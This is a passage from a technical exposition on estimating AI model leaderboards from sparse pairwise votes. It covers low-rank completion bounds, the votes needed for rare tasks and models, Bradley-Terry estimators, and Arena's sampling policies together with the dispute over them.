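| Coding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
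| Mathematics | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Creative writing | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Instruction following | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The two middle columns, which need no cross-group votes, show that the mathematics row is twice the coding row and that the instruction following row is the sum of the coding and creative writing rows. The offsets must follow the same pattern. If cross-group votes give offsets of 1.5 for coding and 0.5 for creative writing, the offsets must be 3.0 for mathematics and 2.0 for instruction following. Cross-group votes on only coding and mathematics would not be enough, because the mathematics offset is always twice the coding offset, and the creative writing offset would remain unknown.

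The argument requires that models within the groups differ along all r factors. Suppose every new model can use a certain tool equally well and no old model can use it at all. This factor separates the groups but does not distinguish any two models within a group, so the within-group votes provide no information about it. The low-rank assumption then allows any offset on any task, and all 200 offsets are unknown again. A difference between generations of models could easily be of this kind.

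Even when the condition holds, cross-group votes on r nearly proportional tasks would leave part of g poorly determined. A few cross-group votes on each of many varied tasks can determine g as well as votes concentrated on r tasks, since they all depend on the same r numbers. With k separate groups instead of two, there are (k − 1)r unknowns.

### Error bounds for individual entries

So far, missing comparisons have had zero probability of being sampled, and the others have been plentiful. When sampling probabilities vary widely, a single error bound for the whole table can be misleading because it describes the worst entry. *Entry-Specific Bounds for Low-Rank Matrix Completion under Highly Non-Uniform Sampling* (Xi, Yu and Chen, 2024) derives a separate bound for each entry. Its results are for noisy entries, each observed independently with a known probability P_ij, so they apply to votes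 only by analogy.

Their lower bound holds for any set of probabilities. No method can guarantee an expected error at entry (i, j) below the order of

σ√(r / min(R_i, C_j)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and R_i and C_j are the expected numbers of observations in row i and column j. The proof supposes that someone reveals all the row factors. Estimating the entry then becomes a regression that uses only the observations in column j. Revealing the column factors instead gives the corresponding limit for the row. With three factors and constants ignored, a row with 300 observations has a limit of 0.10σ, and a row with 30 has a limit of 0.32σ, provided that the columns have at least as many. The entry's own sampling probability matters only through its small contribution to the two totals.

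For the upper bound, Xi and colleagues also assume that the factors follow a normal distribution and that the rows and columns can be ordered so that the probabilities never increase along either. Such an ordering exists if each probability is the product of a task's popularity and a model's popularity, but not if a specialist coding model receives more votes than a general model on coding and fewer on everything else.

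To estimate an entry, their method selects a well-sampled block, adds the entry's own row and column, and ignores the rest of the table. A larger block contains more data but includes more rarely sampled entries, so the method uses the size that gives the best bound. In one example, they split an n × n table into four equal blocks. With n = 10,000 and one of the settings they allow, the probability of observing an entry is close to 1 in the first block, about 1% in the two neighbouring blocks, and about one in 100 million in the last. On average, the last block contains 0.25 observations among its 25 million entries.

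An earlier bound based on the smallest probability gives a uselessly large error for this table, of order 100. The new bound gives an error of order 0.01 in the first block and 0.1 in the last. This bound omits a logarithmic factor of about 260 at this size, so these numbers show how the errors scale but don't predict their size. The analogous claim for score tables is that unpopular models can be ranked on niche tasks without any votes there, if they have enough votes on popular tasks and the niche tasks have enough votes on popular models.

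Xi and colleagues tested the method on 100 × 100 tables of rank 2, averaging over 100 trials. In one experiment, they observed entries with probability 0.05 in the last block and 0.3 elsewhere. Applying the same algorithm to selected blocks instead of the whole table reduced the average error by 12.7% in the first block, 21.3% in its two neighbours and 14.5% in the last. In another experiment, with observation probabilities from 0.025 to 0.989, the average reduction was 17.7%.

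Discarding data helped because the algorithm divides each observation by its sampling probability, which greatly magnifies the noise in rarely sampled entries. A likelihood fit does not magnify the noise this way, so the experiments do not imply that a platform should discard votes before fitting a Bradley-Terry model.

### Which fixed patterns are enough

Other work ignores probabilities and noise, and studies which sets of exactly observed entries determine a low-rank table. These results apply to comparisons if every task uses the same baseline model. Each measured gap is then one entry in a table of scores relative to the baseline, and this table has the same rank as the centred table.

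With one factor, two models' measured gaps on the same task give the ratio of their strengths relative to the baseline. If ratios from different tasks connect all the models, they determine the strengths up to a common scale. The smallest set of ratios that does this forms a tree, so any k of them involve at least k + 1 models. A cycle would include a ratio that the others already imply.

*A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak, 2015) generalises this to r factors. Suppose each task has exactly r + 1 measured gaps, one more than its own weights require, so that each task places one constraint on the strengths of the d non-baseline models. At most finitely many tables fit the data if and only if there are r(d − r) tasks, any k of which together involve at least k/r + r models. If a few models appeared in too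 many of these tasks, some constraints would be redundant. The table is unique if there are also d − r further tasks, any k of which together involve at least k + r models.

With 199 non-baseline models and three factors, narrowing the solutions to a finite number requires 588 tasks, which matches the earlier count. A set of 784 suitably arranged tasks guarantees a unique solution. Each task needs votes on only four of its 199 gaps, or 2%.

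There are two reasons not to plan a platform around this minimum. First, the theorem covers almost every table, except special cases such as tables divided into blocks with zeros between them. Tables close to these special cases have a unique solution, but small errors in the data can change it a great deal. Second, an algorithm may fail to find the unique solution. Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues generated random patterns with r + 1 entries per column and kept those that guarantee a unique solution. A standard iterative algorithm returned the wrong table in every trial.

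Recovering every low-rank table requires a much stricter condition. In *A deterministic theory of low rank matrix completion* (2019), Sourav Chatterjee characterises the patterns of observed entries that allow approximate recovery as the table grows. The pattern must remain dense however the rows and columns are reordered, so observing a large fraction of the entries is not enough. For example, half the table is known if the observed entries fill two diagonal blocks that each span half the rows and half the columns. But if the table has rank one, doubling the row factors and halving the column factors of one block changes both unobserved blocks without changing any observed entry.

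Chatterjee's condition rules out a nearly empty block, which Xi and colleagues can fill in. Chatterjee's result has to cover all low-rank tables, including those that are zero everywhere except in the unobserved block, which no method can recover. Xi and colleagues assume a normal distribution, which makes such tables extremely unlikely because it spreads every factor over all parts of the table.

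### What unseen cells can hide

Predictions for unseen cells rely on the same kind of assumption, and a good fit elsewhere does not show that it holds. In the instruction-following example with votes only on A against B and C against D, suppose that D often breaks a required output format, which lowers its score on this task by 1 for a reason unrelated to the two factors. C's lead over D is now 3.0 instead of 2.0. The two weights become 2 and 4/3 and still fit both gaps exactly, but the predicted lead of A over C rises from 0.5 to about 1.7. A's predicted chance of beating C is now 84%, while the true chance is still 62% because neither A nor C has changed. More votes on the same two pairs would only make the wrong prediction look more certain.

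A third independent gap would expose the misfit, because two weights cannot usually match three unrelated gaps. It would not identify D as the cause, since a peculiar score for any one of the four models could explain the same data. *On Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Robust Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Ashraphijuo, Aggarwal and Wang, 2017) studies tables in which up to g entries per column may be corrupted. Its condition for unique recovery requires at least r + g + 1 observed entries in every column, and the pattern must still be sufficient after any g + 1 entries are removed from each column. Allowing for one peculiar score per task therefore requires more comparisons on every task.

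The observed cells can also provide evidence about the rank. *Rank Determination for Low-Rank Data Completion*, by Ashraphijuo, Wang and Aggarwal (2017), shows that if a table of rank r fits all the observed entries, and the pattern of observed cells allows only finitely many such tables, then the true rank is at most r with probability one. This assumes that the true table is generic among tables of its rank, which excludes a factor confined to a few unobserved cells.

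Real Arena scores are only approximately low-rank. A rank-3 approximation leaves up to 6% of the energy in the ten-category table unexplained. If energy means the sum of squares, as it usually does, the typical departure from rank 3 could be as large as a quarter of a typical score, although part of it is noise in the fitted scores. The 6% figure also does not show whether the departures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few cells.

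Li and colleagues compared low-rank and separate fits after randomly thinning the Arena votes. With 2% of the votes, the low-rank method filled 58% of top-5 places with the wrong model, against 65% for separate fits. With half the votes, it did slightly worse than separate fits, at 22% against 20%. One would expect this if three factors are too few to capture some real differences between tasks, because those differences matter more once sampling noise is small. However, the reference rankings came from separate fits to all the votes, which favours the separate fits. Random thinning also leaves every pair with some chance of appearing, so the experiment does not test predictions for pairs that voters never compare.

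Testing those predictions requires votes in some of the missing cells. In the instruction-following example, 100 votes between A and C would give an estimate of their gap with a standard error of about 0.2, small enough to detect a prediction error of 1.2.

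## When sampling probabilities shrink towards zero

Low-rank structure makes it possible to fill in missing cells, but each task's weights must still be estimated from votes on that task, and each model's strengths from votes on that model. Near-uniform sampling guarantees those votes by setting a minimum relative sampling probability that stays fixed as the table grows. On a real platform, a niche task's relative share may eventually fall below any fixed minimum. Whether its leaderboard remains accurate depends on how many votes the task still collects.

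### Four regimes

Let p_n be the probability that a vote concerns a particular task or model when there are n votes. The expected number of such votes is then np_n. An estimate is consistent if its error goes to zero as n grows. A quantity is identified if unlimited votes under the given sampling law would determine it.

| Sampling of the task or model | Expected votes | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
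| relative probability stays above a fixed constant | at least a fixed fraction of an even share | same order as under uniform sampling | usual rate |
| relative probability goes to zero, but np_n grows without limit | growing, but ever further below an even share | order 1/√(np_n) | consistent at a slower rate |
| np_n stays bounded | bounded | does not shrink to zero | not consistent |
| p_n = 0 | none | no limit except the bound on scores | not identified |

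The table assumes that an even share grows with n and that votes elsewhere determine the rest of the score table well.

Near-uniform sampling allows only the case in the first row of the table. Li and colleagues justify their lower bounds as ensuring that no task or direction goes unobserved in the limit, but it is enough for np_n to grow without limit. A task's leaderboard can therefore still become accurate when the task violates the sampling condition, though more slowly.

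Which row applies depends on n as well as on the formula for the share. The expected number of votes for the niche task with share 1/d_t² is about 810 with 10 tasks and 81,150 votes, but only 1.5 with 200 tasks and 60,000 votes. This expected number increases without limit if n grows like d_t³, but shrinks to zero if n grows only slightly faster than d_t, which is all that the entrywise theorem requires for a square table.

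### A model that rarely appears

Suppose that a model meets the others with total probability ε, that the matches are even and that the opponents' scores are already known. About nε votes then carry Fisher information I each, and the standard error of the model's score is about

1/√(nεI).

With n = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and I = 1/4, the standard error is 0.2 in log-odds. A 95% interval would extend about 0.4 in each direction, so the results for an evenly matched model would be consistent with a win rate from 40% to 60%. If the votes were spread evenly among 30 models, each model would get about 667 votes, and the standard error would be 0.08.

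Three different sampling laws give this model the same 100 expected votes at n = 10,000.

| Probability ε | Votes at n = 10,000 | Standard error | Votes at n = 1,000,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 1/√n | 100 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 100/n | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 |

A single dataset of 10,000 votes could not show which law applies, because the regimes describe what happens as data accumulate. The precision of an estimate depends on the count at the time it is made.

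At ε = 1/n, the model receives one vote on average, regardless of n. It receives none with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 0.37. A finite maximum-likelihood score requires at least one win and one loss, and the chance of getting both is only about 15%.

### Two tables, the same data

We can prove by a two-point argument that no estimator is consistent when np_n stays bounded. The argument uses two score tables that differ in a quantity we want to estimate but usually produce identical data.

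Multiplying one task's row in a score table by −1 exactly reverses that task's leaderboard. If the original table satisfies every assumption on the scores, so does the new one, because it has the same rank, score bound, singular values and coherence, and its rows are still centred. Under these assumptions, only votes on that task can distinguish the two tables.

If λ = np_n, the sample contains no votes on the task with probability about e^(−λ). Both tables produce such a sample with the same probability, and an estimator must return the same leaderboard for it under both. For any two models with different scores on the task, that leaderboard has the wrong order under one of the tables. The probabilities of a wrong order under the two tables therefore sum to at least e^(−λ), so at least one of them is e^(−λ)/2 or more. This bound is 18% at λ = 1 and 11% at the niche task's λ = 1.5, and even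 millions of votes on other tasks would not reduce it.

*On Low-rank Trace Regression under General Sampling Distribution* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2019) gives a simpler version for an entry that no observation covers. Changing that entry raises the table's rank by at most one and has no effect on the data. The paper gives this as its reason for assuming incoherence or limited spikiness as well as low rank. Those assumptions still allow a reversed row, because reversing a row changes neither the rank nor the size of any entry.

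When λ is large, e^(−λ)/2 is negligible, so we need a finer comparison. Consider two tables that differ only in the rare model's lead over the others, by an amount δ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions, is at most λδ²/8 here. Setting δ = 2/√λ makes it at most 1/2. A standard inequality then implies that, for at least one of the tables, any estimator is off by at least 1/√λ with probability at least 1/4. For the model with 100 expected votes, 1/√λ is 0.1. The slower rate of 1/√(np_n) therefore limits every method, not just maximum likelihood.

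### Limited overlap

Econometricians have studied a similar gap between what unlimited data would determine and what a sample can estimate. Khan and Tamer (2010), in *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation*, analyse estimators that weight observations. If identification requires arbitrarily large weights, the parameter is still identified but can no longer be estimated at the regular rate of 1/√n.

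One of Khan and Tamer's two main examples is the average effect of a treatment. If some kinds of patient almost never receive the treatment, the treated and untreated groups overlap little, and the estimate relies heavily on the few such patients who did receive it. The estimate converges at a rate that depends on how quickly the probability of treatment approaches zero across the population. Khan and Tamer warn of numerical instability and large standard errors in such cases.

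As a hypothetical example of how this could arise on an evaluation platform, suppose prompt difficulty x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the platform uses an expensive model on a prompt of difficulty x with probability x². The goal is to estimate the model's average win rate over all prompts without assuming that easy prompts resemble hard ones. The model has a positive probability of being used at every difficulty above zero, so unlimited votes would determine the average.

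With n prompts, the expected number of votes on prompts easier than h is nh³/3. At h = n^(−1/3) this is a third of a vote, so there is a 72% chance that those prompts get no votes. Without votes, their win rate could be anything from 0 to 1, which leaves the overall average uncertain by up to n^(−1/3). For a million prompts that is 1 percentage point, compared with an ordinary sampling error of about 0.1 percentage points. Halving this uncertainty would take eight times as many prompts, rather than the four times needed to halve ordinary sampling error.

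This differs from the rare model because the sampling law stays the same as n grows. The difficulty comes from prompts with sampling probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. A fixed lower bound on these probabilities would restore the regular rate, much as the lower bounds in near-uniform sampling do for a score table.

### What a small lower bound costs

A fixed lower bound c can still be small enough to make estimates poor. Suppose some tasks have relative sampling probability c and the others about 1. The rare tasks get c times as many votes, so judging by vote counts alone, their errors should be 1/√c times as large. In the proof for the nuclear-norm fit, however, the error bound grows as 1/c. At c = 0.01, the factor is 10 based on vote counts and 100 in the proof. Compensating for a factor of 10 would take 100 times as many votes, and compensating for a factor of 100 would take 10,000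 times as many.

Both figures come from dividing noise by curvature. A task with c times the votes contributes c times the curvature but only √c times the noise, so the ratio is √c/c = 1/√c. The convex proof divides a noise level for the whole table by the curvature of the rarest task. The upper sampling bounds control that noise level, which does not fall with c, so the ratio is 1/c.

The two-point argument shows that a factor of 1/√c is unavoidable. The rest of the 1/c comes from the convex stage, and thinning the votes to a uniform sample avoids it when the sampling probabilities are known. The nuclear-norm penalty shrinks rare tasks too much, so this extra factor is not only due to loose steps in the proof.

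A table with a single column makes the shrinkage easy to calculate. Suppose that we observe its entries directly, with noise, and minimise half the mean squared error plus the penalty. The nuclear norm of a single column is its length ‖x‖, and the fit multiplies the average observation for task t by

w_t/(w_t + λ/‖x‖),

where w_t is the task's share of the observations, λ is now the penalty and x is the fitted column. If this shrinks the score of a task with an even share by 2%, it shrinks the score of a task with a tenth of that share by 17%, and with a hundredth by 67%. The shrinkage error therefore grows almost as 1/c at first, then levels off as the estimate approaches zero. Random noise in the observations grows only as 1/√c.

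The refinement by Li and colleagues can remove this excess. Its last step estimates each task's weights from that task's own votes, without a penalty, so the error grows as 1/√c if the model strengths are accurate. This step can still fail when a task has very few votes. In the 200 × 200 example, a task with an even share has 100 votes, but a task at c = 0.1 has only 10 from which to estimate three weights. Even if all ten votes were coin flips, some choice of weights would fit them perfectly about 9% of the time, and the regression would then have no finite solution. Real differences between the models make a perfect fit more likely.

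For an isolated rare entry, the error bound can grow by far less than even 1/√c. Xi and colleagues start from an error bound for directly observed entries that is proportional to 1/√p_min, where p_min is the smallest sampling probability in the table. If one entry has probability 0.000001 and all others have 0.1, that entry inflates the bound for the whole table 316-fold. They then limit the weight on the rare entry to 2 and prove a bound in which the entry adds only 1 to a logarithmic term. For a 200 × 200 table at 99% confidence, this raises the bound by about 5%, ignoring constants. The improvement is possible because the entry's row and column still have many other observations, which a rare task lacks.

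### Failures that average error hides

Suppose that scores in a table with 200 tasks have a root-mean-square size of 1. An estimator has a mean squared error of 0.01 on 199 tasks but returns zeros for the last task, which had no votes. The mean squared error over the whole table is 0.015, so the root-mean-square error rises only from 0.10 to 0.12, even though the last task's leaderboard contains no information.

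One unlearned task adds about 1/d_t to the mean squared error, which vanishes as the number of tasks grows. The total contribution still vanishes if the number of unlearned tasks also grows, as long as their share of all tasks shrinks to zero. Among 10,000 tasks, 100 without any votes would add only about 0.01. An estimator can therefore be consistent in mean squared error while some leaderboards remain meaningless at every table size. The failure does show up in the entrywise error, which stays at 1 or more.

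The guarantee of Cai and Zhou weights errors by traffic, which hides the failure further. When d_t = 200, the niche task with share 1/d_t² has a weight of 0.000025. A completely reversed leaderboard on that task, with a mean squared error of 4, would add only 0.0001 to the weighted error.

Testing the fit on held-out votes has the same problem, because those votes come from the same traffic. Hamidi and Bayati prove that choosing the nuclear-norm penalty by cross-validation gives error bounds similar to those for the theoretical penalty, but these bounds are on the total squared error over the table. Cross-validation selects the penalty whose fit best predicts the held-out votes. The niche task has 1.5 expected votes out of 60,000, so it has almost no influence on that choice. Checking the task's leaderboard would require a test set with enough votes on it.

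### What estimators return without enough votes

Most software will print a score for a task or model with few or no votes. Where that score comes from depends on the estimator.

Unpenalised maximum likelihood has no unique estimate for a model without votes. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) explains that if a group of models is never compared with the others, doubling the strengths of all its members, which adds 0.69 to each of their scores, leaves the likelihood unchanged. A model without votes is a group of one, so the same result applies to it.

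If a model has only wins, the likelihood keeps rising as its score increases. Butler, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describes the result as estimated winning probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A program that maximizes the likelihood by gradient ascent stops when the slope falls below some tolerance, so the tolerance determines the score it reports. For a model with three wins against opponents whose scores are zero, a tolerance of 10^(−4) gives a score of about 10, and 10^(−8) gives about 20. Either score would probably put the model at the top of the leaderboard.

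*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that Ford's condition on wins and losses stays the same whether one centres the scores, fixes one model's score or uses any other linear constraint that anchors the scores.

Ford's condition can be checked only after the votes are collected. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) derives a sufficient condition that depends on the true scores and the comparison graph through the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. If a model appears with probability ε, this eigenvalue is at most about nε/4, so the condition eventually fails as ε shrinks.

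*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a cruder guarantee by bounding the chance that one model wins every vote in some compared pair. With 30 models, a connected comparison graph and odds of at most 9 to 1, 93 votes on every compared pair give at least a 95% chance of a finite estimate. This is conservative because Ford's condition does not require both models in every pair to win a vote.

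A nuclear-norm penalty gives every model a score of zero on a task with no votes. Setting a nonzero row for that task to zero always reduces the nuclear norm and does not change the fit to the votes. The models are then tied, so the ranking depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule. Li and colleagues break ties by a fixed, arbitrary order of the model labels, so the leaderboard is alphabetical if that order is. In the invented table with four tasks, alphabetical order happens to be correct for coding and mathematics, so such a ranking can look plausible. The full refinement would not help, because its final regression would have no data for the task and every set of weights would be a solution.

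With a Bayesian prior, the estimate for a model with no votes is the prior. The table compares these methods for such a model and for one with three wins and no losses against opponents whose scores are zero. For the priors, it gives the most probable score given the votes.

| Method | No votes | Three wins, no losses |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised maximum likelihood | every score fits equally well | infinite |
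| Maximum likelihood with scores between −B and B | every score in the range fits equally well | B |
| Normal prior, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Normal prior, mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 0 | 1.76 |

The winning model's predicted chance of beating an opponent with score zero is 71% under the first prior and 85% under the second. Both figures use the same three votes, so the difference comes entirely from the priors.

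A prior can still be sensible for rare tasks. Centring it on the average leaderboard of the other tasks gives a better default than alphabetical order, and its standard deviation measures the uncertainty when there are no votes. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and evenly matched models, the votes get about 20% of the weight after one vote, 50% after four and 96% after a hundred. If a model's expected vote count stays at four as the platform grows, about half of its estimated score will still come from the prior.

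## Modelling uneven traffic on evaluation platforms

Whether a rare task or model keeps a fixed fraction of an even share depends on how votes arise. On Arena, visitors' prompts largely determine the task probabilities ν, and the platform sets the pair probabilities π by choosing which two models answer. Arena could correct an uneven π by changing its matching rule, but to correct an uneven ν it would have to attract different prompts or redefine the tasks.

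The mix of tasks in a platform's data can depend partly on the platform's own decisions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese prompts made up 16.4% of Arena's total in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, compared with 5–7% in 2023. By January 2025 their share was back to 6.2%. Platforms also clean their data before releasing it, which can change the task shares. When Singh and colleagues deleted repeated prompts from the Arena requests that the company Cohere had received over several months, the number of prompts fell by 20%.

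### How Arena pairs models

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described the site when it had about 240,000 votes on 50 models. It already drew pairs unevenly, concentrating votes on models of similar strength because those comparisons were the most uncertain. They also proposed an adaptive rule, which draws a pair a with probability proportional to the amount by which one more vote would narrow its confidence interval:

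√(s_a²/N_a) − √(s_a²/(N_a + 1)).

Here N_a is the number of votes on the pair so far and s_a² is an estimated variance. For large N_a the expression is about s_a/(2N_a^1.5), so if two pairs have equal variance and one has a quarter as many votes as the other, it is about eight times as likely to be sampled next.

This rule would produce nearly even traffic. If s_a² is the variance of a single vote, p(1 − p), where p is the favourite's chance of winning, then each pair's vote count eventually becomes proportional to s_a^0.4. A pair whose favourite wins 98% of the time ends up with 60% as many votes as an evenly matched pair. Both sampling bounds on pairs would hold comfortably. In simulations by Chiang and colleagues, random pairing needed 54% more votes than the rule to estimate the win rates of all pairs, but only 5% more to estimate the models' scores.

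These confidence intervals require every pair's probability to stay above some fixed positive number. A platform can guarantee a lower bound under any matching rule by choosing the pair uniformly at random in a fraction ε of battles. Each pair's probability is then at least ε times what it would be under uniform sampling, however many models there are.

The published policies are less precise than this rule. LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, published the first, and LMArena (2025) published a later one. The most recent are Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) and its undated successor, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

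| Policy | How often a public model appears | When a model may leave |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, updated in May | no weights given | leaderboard: one month after going offline |
| May 2025 | weight 5 until it has 3,000 votes, then 1; weight 3 for the overall top ten; weight 1 for the best model of each top-ten provider | battles: after 3,000 votes, if newer versions exist and/or several providers offer better models at the same or a lower price |
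| April 2026 | "typically uniform", with more battles for new or leading models | battles: if it is inaccessible, superseded, or beaten by cheaper models from several providers |
| Successor to the April 2026 policy | "typically uniform", with unspecified adjustments | same grounds as in April 2026 |

Suppose the 2025 weights are applied to 60 active models, of which one is new, ten are in the top ten and 49 are neither, and that the probability of a pair is proportional to the product of its two weights. The new model then appears in 11% of battles, each leading model in 7% and each of the others in 2.4%, compared with 3.3% under an even split. A pair of ordinary models has a relative sampling probability of 0.51, and the new model paired with a leading one has 7.7. Since all weights are between 1 and 5, the relative probability of any pair of active models is at least 1/25, however many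 models are active, so active models satisfy the lower bound on pairs.

That guarantee does not cover two groups. The first is unreleased models, which companies can test on the site under anonymous labels. Every battle must include at least one public model, so two unreleased models are never compared directly, and every cell containing such a pair has probability zero. The comparison graph can still connect them through public models. Arena also promises that at least 20% of battles will involve only public models, so unreleased models could appear in up to 80%.

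The second group is retired models. If a model leaves battle mode after 3,000 votes, the standard error of its overall score stays at about 0.04 in log-odds, assuming even matches against opponents with known scores. But its share of all votes keeps falling as new votes come in, and will eventually drop below any fixed lower bound. On the leaderboard of November 2026, 3,000 votes would be 7% of what the average model has. The model's scores on individual tasks remain imprecise, because 3,000 votes spread over 200 tasks is only 15 per task, and the model cannot collect more.

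### The dispute over sampling rates

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million battles with 5,864 battles that they crawled on the site between January and March 2025. In the crawled battles, they asked the models to identify themselves and recorded which ones appeared. They then calculated each model's daily sampling rate, the percentage of that day's battles in which it took part. The highest daily rate for a single model was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka.

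With 60 active models, an even share would be 3.3%, which is also Reka's maximum, the lowest of these. The 34% maximum would be ten times an even share. But maxima exaggerate the differences. The crawl covered about 150 battles a day, so a rate of 34% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and a provider with many models has more chances to record an unusually high day.

Averages over a longer period are less extreme. Singh and colleagues estimate that, from January 2024, proprietary models received 61.4% of the data, 83 open-weight models 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. They counted 243 models in total, so 119 were proprietary. Dividing each group's share of the data by its share of the models gives relative sampling rates of 1.25 for proprietary, 0.87 for open-weight and 0.53 for fully open-source models. These averages can hide large differences within each group,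 but on their own they are compatible with near-uniform sampling.

LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for visitors. The largest companies often have several of the best models, which could explain why they receive more votes but does not fully explain a rate of 34%. Under the weights published in May 2025, even a new model would appear in only 11% of battles if 60 models were active. LMArena may have used other weights earlier in the year, or fewer models may have been active on the day in question.

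LMArena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models because it left out models with downloadable weights. LMArena's own figure was 40.9%. The figures above come from a version of the paper that includes both groups, and they add up to 38.6%, so little of this disagreement remains. Singh and colleagues also reported finding no evidence that the site used the adaptive rule of 2024, and recommended that it do so. Several of them work at Cohere, which submits models to Arena, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to receive too few battles.

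Most of the public argument was about private testing. Singh and colleagues identified 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard before the release of Llama 4. They argued that a company benefits from chance if it tests many variants and publishes only the best score. LMArena calculated that this advantage is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks as new votes arrive. That figure is plausible. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, 3,000 votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. Adjusting for uneven sampling probabilities would not correct this bias, because the votes determine which score becomes public.

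The retirement finding bears most directly on the lower bound. Of the 243 models, 205 had sampling rates close to zero, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Rates were close to zero for 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues warned that retirement could disconnect the comparison graph, and showed in a simulation with seven models that the ranking then becomes unreliable. They did not show that Arena's own graph was disconnected. LMArena promised to mark retired models, and the May 2025 policy introduced a public list.

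### The Arena 140K data

Two 2026 papers by Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun analyse the same release of votes, Arena 140K. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* keeps the 30 models that appeared most often and uses the release's labels to assign each conversation to exactly one of ten categories, such as mathematics, coding or creative writing. This leaves 81,150 votes, with about 7.1 times as many in the largest category as in the smallest.

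That ratio alone bounds the constants in the sampling condition. The smallest category's relative sampling probability is between 0.15, if the other eight categories are all as large as the largest, and 0.62, if they are all as small as the smallest. An even share is 8,115 votes, so the smallest category has between about 1,250 and 5,040 votes. The relative sampling probability of the largest category is between 1.1 and 4.4.

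These constants are moderate partly because of how the data were prepared. Keeping only the 30 most common models removes the rare ones, and using ten broad categories groups rare topics with common ones. Chiang and colleagues grouped Arena prompts by similarity and found 600 topics. The largest contained about 1% of the prompts, six times an even share, and most had less than 0.5%. Their method did not allow a topic with fewer than 32 prompts, so the list is weak evidence of how small topics can be.

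### Models of the task shares

The sampling condition concerns what happens as the table grows, so testing it requires a model that specifies the shares for any number of categories d. The simplest models rank the categories by popularity and give the category of rank k a share proportional to 1/k^s, where a larger exponent s makes the shares fall more quickly.

For s = 1, the unnormalised shares sum to H_d = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d, so the least popular category has a normalised share of 1/(dH_d). Dividing this by the even share 1/d gives a relative probability of 1/H_d, which goes to zero very slowly because H_d grows like log d. It is 0.34 with ten categories, 0.13 with a thousand and 0.07 with a million.

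Steeper laws are much worse because, when s is above 1, the sum of the 1/k^s stays bounded and the smallest relative probability shrinks in proportion to d^(1−s). For s = 2, it is about 0.6/d. When s is below 1, the smallest relative probability approaches 1 − s as d grows, so the lower bound holds.

In a simulation with 200 tasks and 200 models, Li and colleagues drew the task shares and the model shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 5. This is the same as giving each category an independent gamma-distributed weight with shape 5 and dividing by the total. They describe the result as mildly non-uniform, with about a tenfold difference between the most and least likely categories.

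Even this mild model eventually violates the lower bound as the number of categories, d, grows. The chance that a gamma weight with shape 5 falls below a small value x is about x⁵/120. The smallest of d weights is typically near the value of x where this chance equals 1/d, which is (120/d)^(1/5). Since the average weight is 5, the smallest share is roughly 0.5·d^(−1/5) times the average share. This ratio declines slowly, and the number of categories must grow 100,000-fold for it to typically fall to a tenth of its present value.

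The table compares these models. For the Dirichlet shares, it gives the level that one category, on average, falls below or rises above.

| Shares | Smallest relative probability, d = 10 | d = 200 | d = 1,000 | As d grows | Largest relative probability, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays at 1 | 1 |
| Proportional to 1/√rank | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.51 | approaches 0.5 | 16 |
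| Dirichlet(5) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.15 | falls as d^(−1/5) | 3 |
| Proportional to 1/rank | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.13 | falls as 1/log d | 134 |
| Proportional to 1/rank² | 0.065 | 0.003 | 0.0006 | falls as 1/d | 608 |

With power-law shares, the upper bound is usually the more serious problem. Shares proportional to 1/√rank satisfy the lower bound at every size, but they are not near-uniform because the largest relative probability grows like √d/2. With 200 tasks and shares proportional to 1/rank, the least popular task has 17% of an even share, which may be tolerable, but the most popular has 34 times an even share, which inflates the noise level in the convex fit. Dirichlet shares avoid this problem at realistic sizes, so a simulation based on them does not test how an estimator performs when one task dominates.

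### From task shares to cells

A traffic model must also specify how likely each pair of models is to be compared. *Low Rank for Rank*, by Li and colleagues, uses the most general version, which gives every task its own pair probabilities. With ten tasks and 30 models, that is 4,350 probabilities. If the choice of pair does not depend on the task, ten task shares and 435 pair probabilities are enough.

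A further simplification gives each model a popularity q, with all the q values adding up to 1. The platform draws two models independently according to q and draws again if they are the same, so

π({a, b}) = 2q(a)q(b)/(1 − Σ_m q(m)²).

This model needs only one number per task and one per model. It also matches the simulation with Dirichlet shares and the interpretation of Arena's 2025 weights above. It cannot represent a rule that pairs models of similar strength more often, such as the one Arena used in early 2024, because a model's popularity has the same effect for every opponent.

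When traffic follows this model, imbalances multiply. If no q is very large, the relative probability of a cell is approximately

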